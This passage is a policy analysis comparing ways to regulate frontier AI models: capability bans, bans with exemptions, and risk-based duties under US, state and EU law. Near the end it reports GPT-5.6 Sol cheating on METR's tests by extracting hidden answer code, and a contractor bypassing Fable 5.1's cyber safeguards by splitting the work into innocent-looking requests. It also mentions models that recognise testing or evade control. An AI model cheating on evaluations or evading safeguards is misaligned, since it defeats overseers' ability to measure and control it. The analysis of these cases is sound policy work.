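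The amended Act is mostly about disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, with its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A trace of the old clause remains in the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. The developer decides whether to deploy, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, its framework must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when making that decision.

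### Licences, vetting and compulsory tests

Several current proposals would require developers to get some form of clearance before releasing a model. They differ over whether the developer must prove that the model is safe or only let somebody test it.

ControlAI, which drafted Sobel's bill, has also designed a licensing system, set out in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting the system down. Large data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application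 made the model significantly more capable.

A plan for reducing risk does not prove that the risk is low. ControlAI comes closer to requiring proof with a separate prohibition on developing or deploying any system without a safety case, which means the developer must be able to argue robustly that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. Some of its other prohibitions have no such exception, including those on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. ControlAI would therefore ban the most capable systems absolutely and license the rest, much as Sanders and Casar would.

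In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already tests models developers submit voluntarily, or a private verifier licensed by the government. A developer could not release a model that failed. Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

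So under Sexton's scheme a developer must pass the review as well as submit to it. However, he does not say whether a model is approved or blocked if the reviewer cannot reach a conclusion. Under affirmative safety it would be blocked. If the reviewer instead had to find a fault before blocking a model, an overstretched agency would approve most of the models it reviewed. This could easily happen at CAISI, whose $15 million budget Sexton considers far too small. He wants at least $100 million a year.

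Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would only require developers to take part in testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those who deployed a model without complying, even as open weights, would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The article describes no safety standard that a model has to meet, so a developer could apparently cooperate, receive an alarming report about its model, and release it anyway. The department would use the test results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, perhaps including licences.

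### OpenAI's framework and the release of Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, works like an exemption that the company grants itself. In the April 2025 version, a model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a model with either level of capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

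OpenAI first applied the upper level to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company's tests could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI then slowed the release, although it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. For a time, it therefore treated doubt as a reason against release, much as affirmative safety requires.

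OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover previously unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, with no human directing the individual steps. This is essentially the model that the hypothetical statute in the opening case would forbid. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

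Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted the copies saved during training, and begun monitoring its tool use. OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse, even when it is unrelated to security. When an action is flagged, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, while a program that calls the model directly will have its task stopped.

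A categorical ban would have blocked this release, and a ban with an exemption might have allowed it. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged its own safeguards and made the decision, 27 days after it first reported that it could not rule out the Critical level. The release shows that a company can run such a procedure at commercial speed, but not whether the safeguards would have satisfied an official with the power to block it.

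### Limited release as a partial exemption

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, to selected organisations for defensive security work. OpenAI later restricted Astra less tightly, opening most of it to the public and holding back particular functions.

A law could treat either arrangement as a partial exemption. An official would approve a model for stated users, functions and forms of access, and the rest of the ban would stay in force. The company in the opening case might get permission to serve verified security teams well before it could serve the public, since it would have much less to prove. It could check each customer, watch a few hundred accounts closely, and cut off any that were misused. It could later use what it learned to support an application to sell more widely.

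Sexton similarly recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have comparable tools. He also recommends making decisions to release or block a model temporary and reversible wherever possible. Open weights do not fit this arrangement because the developer cannot recall them. Limiting access to a few customers also offers little protection against theft of the weights, or against a model that acts on its own inside the developer's network.

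### What a proof requirement could achieve

Under an absolute ban, a developer gains nothing from better filters, because its model stays illegal. An exemption would let it sell the model once the filters were good enough. Investors who want the product on the market would then have a reason to fund safety research. This incentive depends on whether the official who grants exemptions can tell good safeguards from ones that merely look good in an application.

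A proof requirement could also get developers to disclose information that outsiders lack, such as training records, test results and logs of what the model did inside the company. The Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who complained that these firms have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risk. A developer has some reason to avoid tests that might produce awkward results when the government has to prove danger, but a missing test weakens the developer's application if it has to prove safety itself. Compulsory access of the kind Hawley and Blumenthal propose also helps, but officials then need to know what to ask for.

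Supporters also want to keep the benefits of models that turn out to be safe enough, such as the defensive work of the hospitals and banks in the opening case. Sexton adds breakthroughs in science and education. He argues that developers in the United States already face a government veto, but an unpredictable one. The government issued its June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's guardrails and told officials, who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. With a published test, developers would at least know what they had to show. This is a good argument against the present arrangement, but not against an absolute ban, which would be even more predictable.

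### Whether proof favours rich developers

Proving that a model is safe costs money. A large company can hire hundreds of people to test models and write applications, while a smaller rival may run out of funds waiting for a decision. An established company might then welcome the law because it keeps competitors out.

The objection is weaker for frontier models because their developers are already rich. By June 2024 SB 1047 applied only to models with more than $100 million of training compute, and New York's amended Act reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that can spend $100 million on computing can probably afford a serious safety team. Even so, the smallest company covered would spend a larger share of its budget on proving safety than OpenAI would. California's shortcut for models no more capable than an exempt one would have helped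 such companies, and legislators could revive it for developers that also match the approved model's safeguards. Wasil and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks, so a regulator that applied their scheme consistently would have to ask whether its approvals were adding to that risk by favoring incumbents.

Developers of open weights have a stronger complaint because they cannot rely on filters or monitoring. Researchers have stripped a model's safety training for as little as $200, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. An open-weights developer could therefore prove little except that its model lacked the dangerous capability, while a company hosting the same model could point to its safeguards. Many users of open models are small companies and universities, so they would lose most. This difference in treatment reflects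 a real difference in risk, and changing the application process would not remove it.

### Whether anyone could supply the proof

If no developer can meet the standard, a ban with an exemption is in effect an absolute ban. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, shares the worry that a model might recognise when it is being tested, and adds that dangerous capabilities may appear only after release, when users add tools or further training. Wasil and colleagues admitted in 2024 that research into the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that there were few formal guarantees for any frontier system.

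A limit of 1 in 100,000 seems out of reach if developers have to measure the risk, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. Officials would have to either apply the limit literally and refuse everyone, or accept confident numerical estimates that rest on somebody's judgement. A standard like California's "reasonable assurance" is vaguer, but a developer might be able to meet it.

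Safety is also harder to prove for some systems than for others. A company that hosts a cyber-capable model can show who its customers are, how often expert attackers got past its filters and how quickly it closes abusive accounts. This evidence is incomplete, but it bears directly on the danger. No comparable evidence exists for a system that might outwit its developers. The rule is meant to block such a system, and supporters of an exemption can accept that result.

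Timing is another problem. The Centre for Future Generations wants safety guarantees before development, because once a dangerous model exists, someone may steal it or release it by accident. But California's experience suggests that a developer can establish little about a model it has not yet trained. A law could require different things at different times, such as security and a shutdown procedure before training, and evidence about the finished model before release. SB 1047 did roughly this before the exemption was removed.

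Legislators would also need to describe in advance the kind of evidence that would be enough to lift the ban. If they could not think of any, an absolute ban would be more honest. Developers would then not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model in the hope of a permit, and officials would not face pressure to grant one after the money had been spent.

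## The case for risk-based duties instead of a ban

Supporters of risk-based duties would allow release by default, whereas both kinds of ban forbid it by default. A developer could release a model without asking permission, but its duties would grow with the risk, from publishing information about the model to letting outsiders judge its safeguards. The government could still stop a release that proved dangerous. The law would require good safety practice of every developer instead of treating it as grounds for an exemption.

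Under such a law, the company in the opening case could start selling its cyber-capable model. Its auditors would assess its filters, identity checks and security, and the government would step in only if these safeguards were weak enough to risk a disaster.

### Proportion and defensive uses

A capability ban treats a model that two hundred vetted security teams use on the developer's servers the same as one whose weights anyone can download. Risk-based duties can differ between the two. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, publishing the weights of a model that the developer had previously only hosted would normally count as a "substantial modification", so the developer would have to publish a new report even though the model had not changed.

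Supporters also point to defensive uses, such as finding flaws in a hospital's network so that they can be repaired. Those flaws exist whether or not the company releases its model. If criminals already have a comparable tool, perhaps from a foreign developer, then only they can use one to search for the flaws while release is delayed. But this argument depends on defenders repairing flaws about as fast as attackers exploit them. A hospital may need months to update old equipment, while an attack can take hours. A developer can also give vetted defenders access without a general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defensive uses are therefore a strong argument against a ban with no exemption, but a much weaker one against a ban that officials can lift for chosen users.

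### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all covered developers must publish a report on each new model. They must also notify the state's emergency services office of any critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

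Under SB 53, customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the published frameworks, and a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. But SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and release a dangerous model without violating the framework requirement.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

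The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
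| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance with it; report, usually every three months, on catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

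Registration requires a company to name its owners and contacts and pay a fee. The company does not need anyone's approval to train or release a model. The bill also covers internal use, which addresses one of the problems with a ban on release alone.

Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but finds two faults in its thresholds. First, to count as very large, a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that had spent well over $10 billion but had nothing to sell would not qualify. With revenue below $50 million, it would not even count as large and would face only the lightest duties. Second, the government may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models will fall outside the law.

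Despite these faults, King considers adaptability the bill's greatest virtue. Verifiers propose their own methods and must keep them current, so today's tests are not fixed in statute, and the Commerce Department reviews the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Congress would have to vote to change a statutory list of forbidden capabilities. The bill's flexibility would also let officials weaken the requirements with little public attention, which is one reason supporters of an absolute ban distrust agencies.

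### Benefits against risks

A verifier must decide whether a very large developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The text before the US House of Representatives defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

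The acceptable risk therefore rises with the benefits. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits. The expected loss is $1 billion, far less than the benefits, so the model passes. If a regulator instead limited the chance of that disaster to 1 in 100,000, as Wasil and colleagues suggest for some catastrophes, the model's risk would be a hundred times the limit.

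Weighing benefits makes sense if the model could prevent disasters as well as cause them. A fixed limit might block a system that would reduce the risk of pandemics far more than it increased it. But forecasts of benefits come largely from the company that wants to sell the model, and the people harmed in a disaster may not be the ones who benefit from the product.

A developer does not commit an offence merely by falling short of the standard. A very large developer can face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, or missing a required report. If a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether this is enough, and the developer sends that opinion to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Even if the opinion is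 unfavourable, the developer can keep selling the model unless the danger is imminent. The Commerce Department could partly fix this by setting strict minimum requirements for frameworks, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

### The emergency order

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model when there is imminent danger. Suppose someone publishes a way past the filters on the cyber-capable model, and criminals start to use it against hospitals. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time.

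The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order at the hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The Secretary could replace it with a final order only by making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

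An order can apply to particular users, functions or forms of access, or only while named safeguards are missing. For example, the Secretary might suspend the model's attack functions for the general public but leave them available to vetted security teams. The Secretary must lift an order once the model would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk without it. In effect, an order is a narrow, temporary ban that the government must keep justifying and that good safeguards can end. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

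Other federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. If an order like the one against Anthropic's models in June rested on those grounds, it would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 takes a similar approach. It has the same harm thresholds but a shorter list of causes, which includes biological weapons but not chemical ones. The power to block would therefore apparently not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent.

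The two bills differ most over who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The model would stay available until the judge had seen the evidence and agreed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model without a judge's approval, and no court can review the order while it is provisional, except in a constitutional challenge. A company could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the order was justified.

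Anthropic has an obvious interest in involving a judge, since in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Its concern also applies to other companies, because an official who can shut down a product without a court can use the threat to win unrelated concessions. But a judge with no technical staff may need time to understand a disputed test result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. A company spokesperson described it differently in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, saying it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

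### When a danger becomes imminent

A power to suspend a model only when danger is imminent may come too late. Suppose a model gives a terrorist group the instructions it needs to make a pathogen, and the group then spends eight months in a laboratory. The attack is not imminent in the ordinary sense when the model is released. By the time it is, the group no longer needs the model, so suspending it would not prevent the attack. Open weights raise the same problem, because suspension is useful only before the developer publishes them. A model that has already escaped its developer's control may be impossible to suspend.

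The FRONTIER Act could also be read more broadly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, but the deaths can be months away, so the Secretary could stop the model on the day of release. A court might reject this reading because it would give the word "imminent" almost no effect. Reuters reports that Anthropic's draft requires a "foreseeable, imminent risk", which seems harder to read so broadly.

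Without the word, the Commerce Department could treat every very capable model as an emergency and turn a last-resort power into a licensing system that Congress never voted for. Legislators could keep the word for hosted models, which a developer can switch off, and set a lower threshold for using the power on releases that nobody can reverse.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

Under these bills, the government has to justify stopping a model, but the developer holds most of the evidence. The 72-hour period for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing in July, so the 72 hours would not have started until then.

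The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are meant to fill the gap. They can demand unredacted records and interview staff, and they must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But only very large developers would need a verifier, so a research company with huge spending and no revenue would not have one. The requirement would also start a year or more after enactment.

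Employees are another possible source. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill creates a confidential channel for anyone to report an incident but omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. An employee could therefore lose their job for warning the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

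Full access would not settle every case either. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. A developer that does not understand its model has no undisclosed records that would prove the danger. The government then loses doubtful cases that the developer would lose if it had to prove its model safe.

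How many it loses also depends on how much proof the law requires. The FRONTIER Act requires only "adequate evidence" at the hearing, and a court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A Secretary might meet that standard with a worrying test result and a few expert opinions. Such a regime could therefore stop some releases whose risks are uncertain, if officials knew about them and were willing to act.

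### Progress in Congress

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the full House might vote in December. Since then, Trahan has started rewriting the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, she may proceed without Obernolte, and the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her 19 November outline would also let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the July text would bar states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

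A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Its main sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not apply to a breach like OpenAI's in July, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

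Bills that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has opposed anything that might slow the AI industry, as AP reports.

### The European mixture

Most of the bans in the EU's AI Act concern uses. For example, nobody may market a system for certain kinds of social scoring, or for inferring employees' emotions at work outside medical and safety purposes, however capable the underlying model is. The Act imposes duties, rather than a ban, on general-purpose models with systemic risk.

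A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can ask to be excused from those duties. It must convince the European Commission that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, as it would under a ban with an exemption, but the consequences of failure are much milder because it can still sell the model, though it must carry out the duties.

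A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the duties. A provider that signs its safety chapter defines levels of systemic risk, decides in advance which it will accept, and justifies its choice. Before release, the provider compares the model with those criteria, allowing a margin for error. If it decides the risk is too high, it must hold the model back or add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but does not wait for approval.

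The provider therefore both sets the limit and decides whether its model meets it. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different answers, and the one under more commercial pressure has more reason to set a generous limit. The main difference from OpenAI's decision on Astra is that an outside authority can challenge the result. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use most of these powers only after release.

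### What lawsuits can deter

Risk-based systems also rely on liability. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even where no regulation specifies how. This can work well for harms of ordinary size, because the developer knows its own product and can choose the cheapest way to make it safer.

The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the developer could pay. If a disaster has probability p and does harm H, the expected harm is pH, but a developer with assets A expects to pay at most p × min(H, A), because it cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could cut the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent by spending $2 billion a year. The safeguard would save the public $10 billion a year in expected harm, five times its cost. It would save the developer only $500 million a year in expected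 damages, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. The problem is worst for the disasters that most worry supporters of a ban, because nobody could sue if humans lost control of AI altogether. Victims of smaller disasters may also struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm, especially if a criminal used it or somebody had modified its weights.

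Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy. When a developer's conduct causes a modest harm but could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Because the actual harm was modest, the developer would still be able to pay. However, the scheme works only if small accidents come before large ones, and courts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen.

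### Protection from lawsuits in return for good practice

Some proposals would offer developers protection from liability in return for good safety practice. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, set out one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify developers that met their safety standards. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The scheme would reward good practice without banning anything, and developers would know the standard in advance instead of having a jury decide it afterwards.

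The early text of California's SB 813, from 2025, proposed a similar exchange. A developer sued over personal injury or property damage could have relied on a certificate from an approved private body. The bill's terms changed before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, so the early text illustrates the idea but should not be used to interpret the enacted law.

Illinois's SB 3444 would require much less of developers than proving that a model is safe. The bill, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that met these conditions would not be liable for critical harm caused by ordinary negligence,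 and no outside body would have to find its safety practices adequate.

SB 3444's protection from liability would also start at too low a level of damage. A company worth $100 billion can pay for a $1 billion or even a $50 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a strong reason to be careful. SB 3444 would remove much of that reason. Immunity for a $2 trillion disaster would take less protection away from the public, because the company couldn't pay for most of the damage anyway.

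The FRONTIER Act offers developers no such shield, and it leaves states free to enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, which seems to preserve ordinary negligence claims. It does protect licensed verifiers, whom victims of a catastrophe could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But it also means that careless verifiers would face little financial risk, although they could still lose their licence and reputation.

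## Whether capability is a good measure of danger

The three positions differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how closely capability tracks danger. If almost every model above a threshold is too dangerous to release, an exemption achieves little, because hardly any developer would deserve one. If developers could safely release many of those models, a flat ban blocks many safe releases, and an exemption could allow some of them.

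A capability threshold can ban harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Legal theorists call a rule overinclusive when it forbids things its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and underinclusive when it allows things its purpose gives reason to forbid. An exemption can free a harmless model from an overinclusive ban, but it doesn't stop the release of a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Why lawmakers choose capability

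Koessler and colleagues consider direct estimates of risk unreliable, partly because there are few past incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about criminals, terrorists and society's weak points. Capability is easier to measure because testers can give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes.

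A capability test also depends less on the developer's promises than a risk estimate does. A low estimate may assume that the company will still be running its filters and monitoring accounts next year. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates if they cannot release a model without one.

Koessler and her colleagues derive capability thresholds from risk. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable and maps the ways a model could contribute to harm. It then works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards, and that level becomes the threshold. Legislators who skip this work and simply pick a capability may be much stricter about one danger than another without noticing. Koessler and her colleagues would also let a developer release a model above the threshold with adequate safeguards, so their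 argument for measuring capability does not support a flat ban.

Agreeing on an acceptable risk is hard too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of risk limits in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

A simple formula shows how much a capability test leaves out. For one kind of misuse, the expected harm in a year is roughly

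R = N × a × q × s,

where N is the number of people who would attempt an attack, a is the share of them who get usable help from the model despite its safeguards, q is how much that help raises their chance of success, and s is the harm a successful attack does. Capability tests mostly measure q. If q is close to zero, the risk is low whatever the developer does, so a low score is good evidence that a model is safe in this respect. If q is high, the risk still depends on a. A developer whose safeguards stop 99 attackers in 100 runs a hundredth of the risk of one whose safeguards stop nobody, although both models get the same score.

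### Scores that depend on the test

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered the results of capability tests "significantly less uncertain" than estimates of risk. Two results from 2026 show how uncertain the tests can be. A legal threshold would have the same problems, although neither result comes from a test of danger.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and make a plan. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the test ran Astra with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning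 between requests and condense long conversations. The results also varied with the setting for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law banned every model that scored above 80 per cent, Astra would be legal with one harness and illegal with the other, even though its weights would be the same. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

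The higher score seems more relevant to a ban, since attackers will use the best tools they can get. But those tools may improve after an official has tested the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July how far software settings could raise the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People also repeat scores without saying how the models were tested. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

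The other result comes from METR, which evaluates frontier models. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and estimates its "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) struggled to measure Sol's time horizon because it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

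When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If models with a time horizon above 100 hours were banned, whether Sol was legal would depend on how cheating was counted. It isn't obvious how to count it, because a model that breaks into the hidden part of a test has failed the programming task but shown some of the skill that a ban on models capable of hacking would target.

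METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. So an official who judges systems by capability in order to avoid trusting the developer may still end up trusting the developer's test scores.

None of this matters much for a model far below the threshold, but a law aimed at the frontier will probably set its threshold near the best models of the day, where small differences in method decide which models are banned. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety for all thresholds of this type. With a limit of 30 hours, an official might use the top of METR's lowest interval, 40 hours, and ban Sol even though the best estimate was 11.3 hours. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt about a dangerous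 capability, but it also bans more harmless models, which leaves more errors for an exemption to correct.

### One model in two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with extra safeguards against dangerous uses in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users of Mythos 5.1.

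In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. In Fable 5.1, a probe of the model's internal activity flags anything related to hacking, and a separate model helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. These safeguards triggered consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8.

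The statute in the opening case would forbid both products. Legislators who wanted to treat them differently could test what an ordinary customer can get each product to do. But this test would measure safeguards as well as capability, so the official would again have to judge how well the filters work and whether the company will keep using them.

The products also differ only as long as the safeguards hold. Anthropic considers them extremely difficult, but not impossible, to bypass. One contractor spent about 74 hours trying to bypass them and never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, it got one by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without the filters.

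Even a test of a plainly dangerous skill does not measure danger directly. Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach, and without some of its other defences. The next version of Firefox had already fixed the flaws. Mythos 5.1's success rate of 98 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how often it could break into the computers of people with up-to-date browsers. Even with a precise score, Anthropic had to judge how dangerous the model was. It placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, partly because it had not yet seen the model develop new methods of attack.

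### Whether an exemption could cover open weights

Users can strip the safeguards from open weights, so the share a in the formula is close to 1. Capability is therefore a much better measure of danger for open weights than for a hosted model, and a flat ban on releasing them leads to fewer mistakes.

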